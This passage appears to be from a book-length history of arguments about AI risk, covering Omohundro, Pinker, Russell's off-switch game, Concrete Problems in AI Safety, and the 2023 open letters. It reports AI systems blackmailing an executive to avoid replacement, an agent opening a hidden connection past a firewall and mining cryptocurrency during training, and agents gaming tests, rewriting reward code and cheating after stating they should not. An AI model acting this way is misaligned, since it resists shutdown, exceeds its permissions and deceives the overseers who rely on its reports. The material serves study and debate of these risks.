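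Armstrong worked at the institute that Bostrom directed, so his mixed assessment was not that of a hostile critic. He and his colleagues concluded that Omohundro's predictions worked much better as a warning of what could happen than as a claim about what must happen. They compared Omohundro's theory to supply and demand curves, which describe simplified people and can be useful even when real people behave differently. A designer could use the theory in the same way, by explaining how and why a particular AI would differ from the simplified AI it describes.

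The psychologist Steven Pinker rejected much more of the argument. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he accused its supporters of confusing intelligence with motivation, writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argued that people seek to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection gave them those desires along with their intelligence, and that engineers would not have to put the same desires into a machine.

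Bostrom could accept all of this, since the orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. His agent seeks resources because they help with whatever goal it already has. An article in Scientific American gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot would have a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Pinker's argument works against stories in which machines want power for its own sake, as a human tyrant might.

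Pinker also argued that the paperclip example refutes itself. It requires people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. Pinker considered interpreting a speaker's intent and balancing conflicting goals to be part of intelligence.

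But a machine may understand an intention without acting on it. A coding agent that rewrites a failing test may be able to explain that the programmer wanted a working program. Pinker's argument about testing is stronger. Makers of cars and aircraft learn from accidents, and he notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks. But that process requires people to survive the accidents and have time to fix the cause, and Norbert Wiener thought they might not have time. Pinker's confidence also rested partly on the AI of 2019, which he said could handle only problems that needed no abstract or step-by-step reasoning, a limit that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has shown no longer applies.

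Pinker also wrote that an AI seeking power would be "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated with it. Good had described in 1970 how a machine might obtain that cooperation. Companies now provide it voluntarily when they connect agents to their computers.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raised a more technical objection in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024). He asked what a perfectly rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were selected at random, and found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more options later. He found no general bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

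A simple example shows why an agent might favour actions that leave it more choices later. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one door leads straight to one of them while another leads to a room where the agent can choose among the other nine. If its desires are random, its favourite outcome is behind the second door nine times in ten. But being switched off doesn't always limit an agent the way the first door does. An agent that has finished its task, or that expects someone else to finish it, may get its favourite outcome even if it is switched off.

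Gallow's result undermines the claim that almost any goal leads to a search for power. It is less relevant to the agents people build, whose objectives are far from random. Customers want agents that finish long and difficult tasks, and access and computing power often help with these. Developers also train agents to accept correction, which counters the incentive to gain power. Researchers cannot determine by logic alone which effect is stronger in a given system, but by 2025 they had systems on which to test it.

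### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a set of experiments on 16 leading models from several developers. In the main experiment, a model worked as an email assistant at an invented company, with an objective such as promoting American industry. It read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers deliberately gave it no easy, harmless way to prevent the replacement.

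They ran the scenario 100 times for each model and counted how often the model threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often misunderstood the scenario, and in a version adapted for them the rates were 9 and 1 per cent. Blackmail rates therefore varied widely between models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every capable system must have this tendency.

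When the researchers varied the set-up, models still blackmailed if they faced either replacement or a company whose plans conflicted with their objective, but hardly ever did if they faced neither. Explicit instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was in a test. The model may behave worse when it treats the stakes as real. It may also sometimes treat a contrived scenario as fiction and play the villain that the story seems to call for. Anthropic reported that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

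A month later, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, criticised this kind of research in "Lessons from a Chimp". They compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers do not want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some of the ape researchers treated striking anecdotes as evidence of language. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, he found that Nim was largely copying his teachers.

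Summerfield and colleagues thought that researchers studying AI scheming were making similar mistakes. They argued that this research relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked a clear theory or proper comparisons, and described models in words such as "wants" and "pretends" that assume what the research is supposed to prove. They recommended stricter experiments but did not claim that scheming was impossible.

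Part of this criticism does not apply to the blackmail study, which used repeated runs and compared conditions with and without a threat. The criticism applies more to how the results are interpreted. The scenario was built to leave few other options, so a high rate of blackmail does not show how often an agent would do this at work. Nor does it show that the model calculated, as Omohundro's robot would, that it had to survive to achieve its objective. Models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of stories about employees and machines who fight dismissal, and the model may have been imitating those.

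### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

Another incident occurred without an invented company or planted email, while a group linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, an agent for programming and other computer tasks. The agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from affecting other systems. The developers described the incident in "Let It Flow", a technical paper dated 31 December 2025.

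One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital coins. The team at first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs, and the team found from its records that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was running commands.

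In one episode, the agent opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer, which could let traffic past the firewall's protection against incoming connections. It also diverted some of the group's graphics processors, the expensive chips used for training, to mine cryptocurrency. The developers said neither was part of any task it had been given, and called the behaviour an instrumental side effect of learning to use tools.

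The incident is better evidence than the blackmail experiment that such behaviour can arise without a staged scenario, but it is weaker evidence for Omohundro's explanation. Computing power and a way round the firewall are the sort of resources he had in mind, but an agent in training had no obvious use for cryptocurrency, and mining it took processors away from the training. The agent may simply have happened to produce commands that appeared in its training data. The link between means and end was much clearer in 2026, when AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a test.

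## Stuart Russell and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety": the warning restated for machine learning

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that has introduced many AI researchers to their subject. In the 2010s he began to argue that the field's definition of intelligence contained a mistake. His criticism applied to systems his colleagues were already making, unlike Bostrom's imaginary paperclip machine. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by six researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, restated the worry as a set of problems that could be studied by experiment. By 2026 several groups were measuring how often the leading models cheat.

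### The standard model

Russell criticises what he calls the *standard model* of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. A route finder, for example, minimises the length of a journey, and a reinforcement learning agent maximises its total reward. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces this model to the view, at least as old as Aristotle, that people act intelligently when they choose actions likely to achieve their objectives. Russell accepts this definition for people, who are entitled to objectives of their own, but argues that it was a mistake to apply it to machines. As a machine becomes more intelligent in this sense, it gets better at achieving the objective it was given, whether or not that objective was the right one.

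This does no harm in a game such as Go, but outside such games Russell sees very little chance that anyone can state an objective completely and correctly. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell credit Norbert Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960.

Russell's usual present-day example is social media. A program that chooses posts to maximise clicks can show people what they already like, or it can gradually change them into people whose clicks are easier to predict. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that such programs learn to change people. His evidence is a magazine article that he helped to write, and he says only that the effect may be adding to political extremism. The example explains the mechanism well but is weak evidence that it has happened.

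Many of Russell's colleagues were unmoved. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Oren Etzioni, who had co-written the 1994 call for software agents that do no harm, complained that predictions of doom ignored benefits such as fewer car accidents. Russell asked whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". Pinker argued that a culture of safety would take care of the risks. Russell answered that such a culture consists of people pointing out ways a system can fail, and that in AI "the standard model is the failure mode".

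### What happens to the things nobody mentions

Russell (2014) described the difficulty mathematically in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge.org. He wrote that when an objective includes only some of the many variables that determine the state of the world, a system that optimises it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

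A hypothetical delivery firm has ten units of effort to divide between speed, volume and safety margin, which includes vehicle checks and rest for drivers. The manager cares about all three but tells a machine to maximise speed plus volume. Because the firm needs all three, its real value in this example is the three numbers multiplied together. The machine starts from the present arrangement and moves one unit of effort at a time.

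| Speed | Volume | Safety margin | Objective (speed + volume) | Real value (all three multiplied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 36 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The objective doesn't penalize safety, but the margin falls to zero because keeping it takes effort that would score points elsewhere. Any plan that keeps one unit of margin can score at most 9. The first step causes the firm no loss, so a manager who checked the results at that point would see only a better score. Most of the loss comes in the last two steps.

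Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, a shared limit forces trade-offs between them, and the machine's objective omits at least one. If the machine's changes settle into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by reducing it slightly to increase an attribute the objective includes, so that state would not be final.

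They illustrate the model with a website whose owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. An equal split gives 5 of each, a total of 20. Suppose the objective counts only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero. The machine raises those two to about 7.1 each and cuts the other two to zero. The score on the objective rises from 10 to about 14, while the total the owners care about falls from 20 to about 14.

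Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that, in theory, the person can end up better off by changing the objective at regular intervals. The delivery manager could add safety to the objective after the second or third step. This keeps a person in the feedback loop, as Wiener wanted, but it works only if the manager checks the results in time.

The word "often" in Russell's claim matters, because *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the claim is not obviously true when the variables need only reach ordinary values. If the manager asked for a speed of 4 and a volume of 4, the machine could meet the order and leave two units of margin alone. But it might still use those units to make sure it met its targets, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips.

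In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent achieves them. They proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will do much worse than one that acts at random, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The danger comes from competence; a robot with an untrained control program just falls over. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount makes it useful as well as safe.

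The proof assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best possible plan, and that a world rearranged to suit a randomly chosen objective would be far worse than the present one. No existing agent comes close to planning that well. Marklund and colleagues themselves describe most known cases of reward hacking as benign.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes that people stop giving machines fixed objectives. He set out three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019): the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour, including what people choose, ask for, forbid and leave undone. He and his colleagues call this problem an *assistance game*, in which the person and the machine play for the same payoff but only the person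 knows what it is.

Uncertainty about what people want affects a machine's behaviour only if the machine can still learn more. If it can't, it does best to average over the possibilities and treat the average as its objective, which is the standard model again.

Russell reports that the most common reply he hears from AI researchers is that people can always switch a machine off. But Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to prevent that. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, works out when a machine would have a reason to leave its switch alone. In the game, the machine can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

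Suppose an agent is considering whether to delete a folder of old records. It thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that its owner wants the space, which would make deletion worth +10 to him, and a probability of 0.4 that he needs the records, which would make it worth −20. The owner knows which is true. The expected values are:

- Deleting the folder without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
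- Proposing the deletion and waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

Waiting is best because the owner stops the deletion exactly when it would hurt him. The agent loses nothing by being stopped, since it aims to benefit him and can infer from his pressing the switch that the deletion was a bad idea. If the owner tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the agent would do better to switch itself off.

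The result holds even when the agent has little doubt. If the agent were 90 per cent sure that its owner wanted the space, deleting without asking would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and waiting would be worth 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better when the agent thinks the action might be either good or bad.

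### When the person errs or the machine is certain

Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever choice is right. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. This is above zero as long as he is wrong less than about 43 per cent of the time, so an agent with this much doubt should still defer to a fairly careless owner.

The more confident an agent is, the less error it should tolerate from its owner. An agent that is 90 per cent sure should defer only if its owner errs less than about 18 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent the limit falls to about 2 per cent, and an agent that is completely sure should not defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

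The car is right to ignore the toddler because it knows better. But a machine that has wrongly become certain would, by the same reasoning, ignore an adult trying to correct it. A machine is supposed to learn what people want, so its uncertainty should shrink over time, along with its reason to accept correction. Designers cannot solve this by keeping it permanently unsure, because a machine with no idea what people want is useless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the right level of uncertainty as a fine balance.

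The game also makes the owner the agent's only source of information and leaves out the time he spends answering it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and only then decide whether to act. If an agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour had to wait for an answer before each one, its owner might as well do the work himself.

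In *If We Succeed*, Russell acknowledges several unsolved problems. A machine that watches someone lose at chess and assumes that people always act on their preferences will conclude that the player wanted to lose. Different people want incompatible things. People's preferences also change, and a machine might alter them if that is easier than satisfying them. Russell suspects that social media programs already do this.

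Judging deference by behaviour alone can also be misleading. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes simple grid puzzles, first designed to test the safety of reinforcement learning agents, that researchers rewrote as text for language models. In the puzzle about interruption, the models scored well on a hidden measure of safety, but closer inspection showed that they had misunderstood the puzzle and acted safely only by accident.

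### Five problems and a cleaning robot

While Russell was proposing to replace the standard model, researchers working within it were cataloguing how it fails. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as a case in which designers had some task in mind but the system they built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They illustrated five kinds of accident with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

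- *Negative side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean the room.
- *Reward hacking*: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision or covers the mess with something it cannot see through.
- *Scalable oversight*: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but its owners do not have time to tell it what to do with every object.
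- *Safe exploration*: the robot learns by trying things out, and one of the things it might try is putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift*: the robot learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous on a factory floor.

The vase and the hidden mess result from a wrong objective. In the phone example, the designers may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. A machine with a correct objective can still cause accidents while it is learning, as with the mop, or when it meets something new, as on the factory floor. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore widened the warning beyond the wrong objectives that Wiener, Bostrom and Russell had concentrated on.

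Amodei and colleagues argued that the same few causes lead different designers to set wrong objectives. A cleaning robot can judge an office only through its camera, so it is in effect rewarded when the camera shows no mess, even if the office is dirty. A measure may also stop tracking the goal once a machine pursues it, which economists call *Goodhart's law*. A robot that uses more bleach has usually done more cleaning, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. In a real case from earlier research, a program that evolved electronic circuits was supposed to produce one that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

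To limit side effects, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested penalising an agent for changing its environment too much, an idea that later researchers developed. It also proposed penalising an agent for putting itself where it could easily do damage, such as by carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. To counter reward hacking, it suggested isolating the agent from the system that computes its reward and planting *trip wires*, deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone. It warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while misbehaving elsewhere.

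"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had three authors at Google Brain and one at OpenAI, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later helped to found Anthropic. Arthur Samuel could dismiss Wiener as an outsider who misunderstood computers, but nobody could say that of these researchers. They thought that AI would probably be overwhelmingly beneficial and that talk of superintelligence led to imprecise speculation. "One need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", they wrote. For each problem they proposed experiments that anyone who doubted them could run, such as sending an agent through a new obstacle course of vases every time to see whether it learned to avoid them without being told.

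With this approach, the paper gives power-seeking, the centre of Bostrom's argument, no heading of its own, and it mentions the question of whether a machine would let people shut it down only in passing, under side effects. The list also sorts accidents by what went wrong in the technical design. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems with real cases to look for what such a classification misses. Knight Capital's losses, which came partly from the way the firm was run, suggest that it misses organisational causes.

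### The boat that never finished

*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a December 2016 OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers trained the agent to maximise its score, assuming that the score would reflect success in the race.

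The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, and it never needed to finish. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

The targets in CoastRunners were meant to encourage the agent along the way, since an agent that earns nothing until the finish line may never find it by chance. But Google DeepMind (2020) points out that such extra rewards can change which behaviour scores best. They are safe if they depend only on progress, so that the agent gains points for moving forward and loses the same number for moving back. A full circle then earns nothing, whereas in CoastRunners the agent gained points on every lap of the lagoon and never lost any.

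Clark and Amodei called the behaviour harmless and amusing in a game, and suggested that the agent might have learned better from watching people race or from a small amount of human feedback. Modern language models are trained on a great deal of text about races, rules and cheating, while the boat's agent had only its score to learn from, so the language models' failures are harder to explain by a lack of knowledge.

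### How often current models game their objectives

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested leading models, mostly from 2025, in eight settings. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to complete a set of written tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model can read the checking program, which looks only for an answer in the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

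Every model gamed the objective at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models did so least often. Telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness, or giving it a way to abandon the task, reduced the rate substantially but not to zero.

The study also examined reinforcement learning as a possible cause. Developers use it to teach models to reason, rewarding them for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. In four pairs of models, the version with this training gamed its objectives between 32 and 170 per cent more than the version without it. At those rates, a model that had gamed 20 tasks in 100 would game between 26 and 54. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the versions without the training could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. On another benchmark,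 which *SpecBench* cites, gaming rose from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent after reinforcement learning.

By mid-2026 cheating was making it difficult to measure what models could do. In June the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled human would need. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. Measuring these systems often depends on the companies that build them, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

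In September 2026, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made the widest comparison, giving nine agents difficult tasks in ten categories. Most of them included a planted clue to a way of cheating, much like the trip wires of 2016. In one task, the agent must use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, and a file on the computer contains the coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but merely noticing it does not. The table gives the results for five of the agents, as percentages.

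| Agent | Mathematical research | Office work | Software engineering | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 100 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 55 | 0 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 75 | 94 | 53 | 70 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 55 | 15 | 78 |

The two Claude models come from the same company, but their rates differ by a factor of four, so general capability alone cannot explain the rates. Good behaviour in one kind of work also does not carry over to another. GPT-6 Astra never looked for the existing fix in the programming tasks, where cheating had been notorious, but it opened the planted proof or its equivalent in nine out of ten mathematical tasks.

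Some agents cheated after stating that they should not. Claude Opus 5, asked to design a protein for an assessment, found a colleague's submission, wrote that it should not look at or copy it, and opened the file in its next command. Telling agents "Don't cheat!" or reminding them to work independently often helped, although Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after the reminder. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated no less than the others. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI, quotes a study in which models wrote out a rationale in 72 per cent of the episodes where they gamed a task. They often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

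These percentages do not measure how often an agent cheats in ordinary use, because the researchers chose hard tasks and planted opportunities to cheat. Small differences in wording can also change the percentages a lot. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues replaced one sentence in a chess task so that it asked agents to show their ability against other players instead of beating the best chess programs. A low score shows only that an agent did not take the particular opportunities the researchers planted.

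*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, was even more cautious. It examined two earlier studies of reward hacking and judged that together they gave a consistent but weak signal. In one study, models that had learned to game a series of easy tasks went on to rewrite the code that computed their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, and the training that preceded it might never arise naturally, but further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour.

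In July 2026, three months before that review, OpenAI's models had already gone outside a test to cheat on it, breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

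## Public letters and policy proposals before the summer of 2026

Two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, five researchers argued in *Science* that nobody could safely test a sufficiently capable agent, and that governments should ban companies from building one. Experts had been warning the public since 2000, at first by appealing to scientists and later by demanding laws. Some critics replied that the danger was too remote to discuss. Others thought discussing it helped companies whose products were already doing harm.

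### Joy's call to give up dangerous research

Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In his Wired magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines from single molecules) could lead to human extinction. He feared self-replication most. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". He expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030.

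The passage that first disturbed Joy described a slower loss of control. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions were better than their own. Eventually society would be too complex for people to run, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Samuel Butler had predicted a similar dependence in 1863. Joy found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and learned only when he turned the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but thought the argument needed an answer.

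Joy proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies. The United States had already relinquished biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He admitted that compliance would be harder to check this time, because companies were doing most of the research and the same work had both useful and dangerous applications.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied to Joy that the technologies were inevitable and needed responsible oversight instead. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, accused Joy of extrapolating from the technology and ignoring the society around it. As late as 1974, experts had predicted that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Genetically modified food had also seemed unstoppable until protesters, regulators and shoppers turned against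 it.

These examples show that society can slow a technology down, but a power plant takes years to build and shoppers can refuse a food. Brown and Duguid also mocked "forever-just-around-the-next-corner natural language processing" as a forecast that never came true, but it since has. Joy's essay has a different weakness, in that he said little about why a robot would do something its makers did not want, apart from making copies of itself.

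### From reassurance to concern

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American scientific society. He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering DNA.

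Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel doubted that machines would set off an intelligence explosion or that people would lose control of them on a large scale. Members suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The biologists of 1975 had faced sudden advances, whereas AI researchers were openly disappointed with their own progress. Slow progress is a reason to think a danger is distant, but the danger may still be real, and the interim report does not address Omohundro's 2008 argument. The panel did recommend more research on verifying how complex systems might behave, "to minimize unexpected outcomes".

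Five years later, Bart Selman, who had chaired the panel with Horvitz, wrote in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had found the warnings too alarmist and that they had come from outside the field. Since then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had become more concerned, mainly because computers were finally beginning to see.

In January 2015 many of these researchers signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before. The signers included Etzioni, Weld, Omohundro, Bostrom, both chairs of the panel, the founders of DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory. They called for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". They mentioned "potential pitfalls" but no catastrophe, which probably explains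 how people who disagreed about the danger could all sign.

The accompanying paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), was more explicit. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its dust container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. As Parnas had pointed out, a mathematical proof cannot reveal this kind of error. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark called for research on how people could correct a system after switching it on, and on two of the subgoals Omohundro had described, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources.

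They also argued that the chance of very capable AI did not have to be high to justify this research, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance comparison works for a modest research budget, but it is a less convincing argument for stopping development, which costs much more.

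The letter raised money for research. Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that Elon Musk pledged $10 million because of who had signed it. The first grants, about $7 million in all, went to 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Outside experts would help write safety rules during the pause and then audit compliance. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers on 29 March, among them Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.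 The total later passed 31,000.

The signers of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter described a race to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. They also asked about propaganda and job losses, so the letter was only partly a warning about machines pursuing goals. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

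No leading laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) cited hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since politicians had also been watching ChatGPT spread since the previous November.

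In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. The statement didn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so a signer might have had in mind a runaway agent or a terrorist with an AI-designed virus. It also called for no specific action, so the company heads could sign it without changing what their companies did.

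### Too early, or a distraction

Ng, who had compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, called the proposed pause a terrible idea. He thought it would delay useful products in education and health care, and that only governments could enforce it. LeCun, who had signed the mild letter of 2015, also opposed the pause. He said debate about existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. In his view, nobody could make such a machine safe before knowing how to build it, just as nobody in 1930 could have made a turbojet safe.

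LeCun's comparison, like Pinker's argument from safer cars and aircraft, assumes that engineers will have time to learn from early failures. His use of a cat as a benchmark also turned out to be a poor test of danger, because by the summer of 2026, agents that still lacked a cat's grasp of the physical world had broken into other companies' computers. Ng and LeCun had a stronger case against the pause itself, because its supporters never explained what a laboratory would have to demonstrate after six months to resume.

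Researchers in AI ethics objected to the pause letter for a different reason. The first work it cites is a 2021 paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days the four published a reply rejecting the letter. They wrote that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. Such warnings can also flatter the companies by implying that their products are remarkably powerful. In October 2023 Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to obtain rules that would hurt their open-source competitors.

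Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest reply in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They wrote that dealing with present harms and preparing for later ones was "not a question of either/or", because the two often had similar causes and solutions. The pause letter partly supports this, since its signers also asked for audits, liability for harm and labels on synthetic media. But legislators have limited time, so it was fair for the ethics researchers to ask whose problems would come first.

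The suspicion about motives is more plausible for the company heads than for the academics, who later asked for rules that would have stopped the companies' most ambitious work. Present and future harm also became harder to tell apart once agents began to delete people's files.

### Bengio's rogue AIs

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and LeCun. In May 2023 Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. His argument has four steps:

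1. Brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle be as intelligent as a person.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would overtake people, because it could read far faster, copy itself and pool what all the copies had learned.
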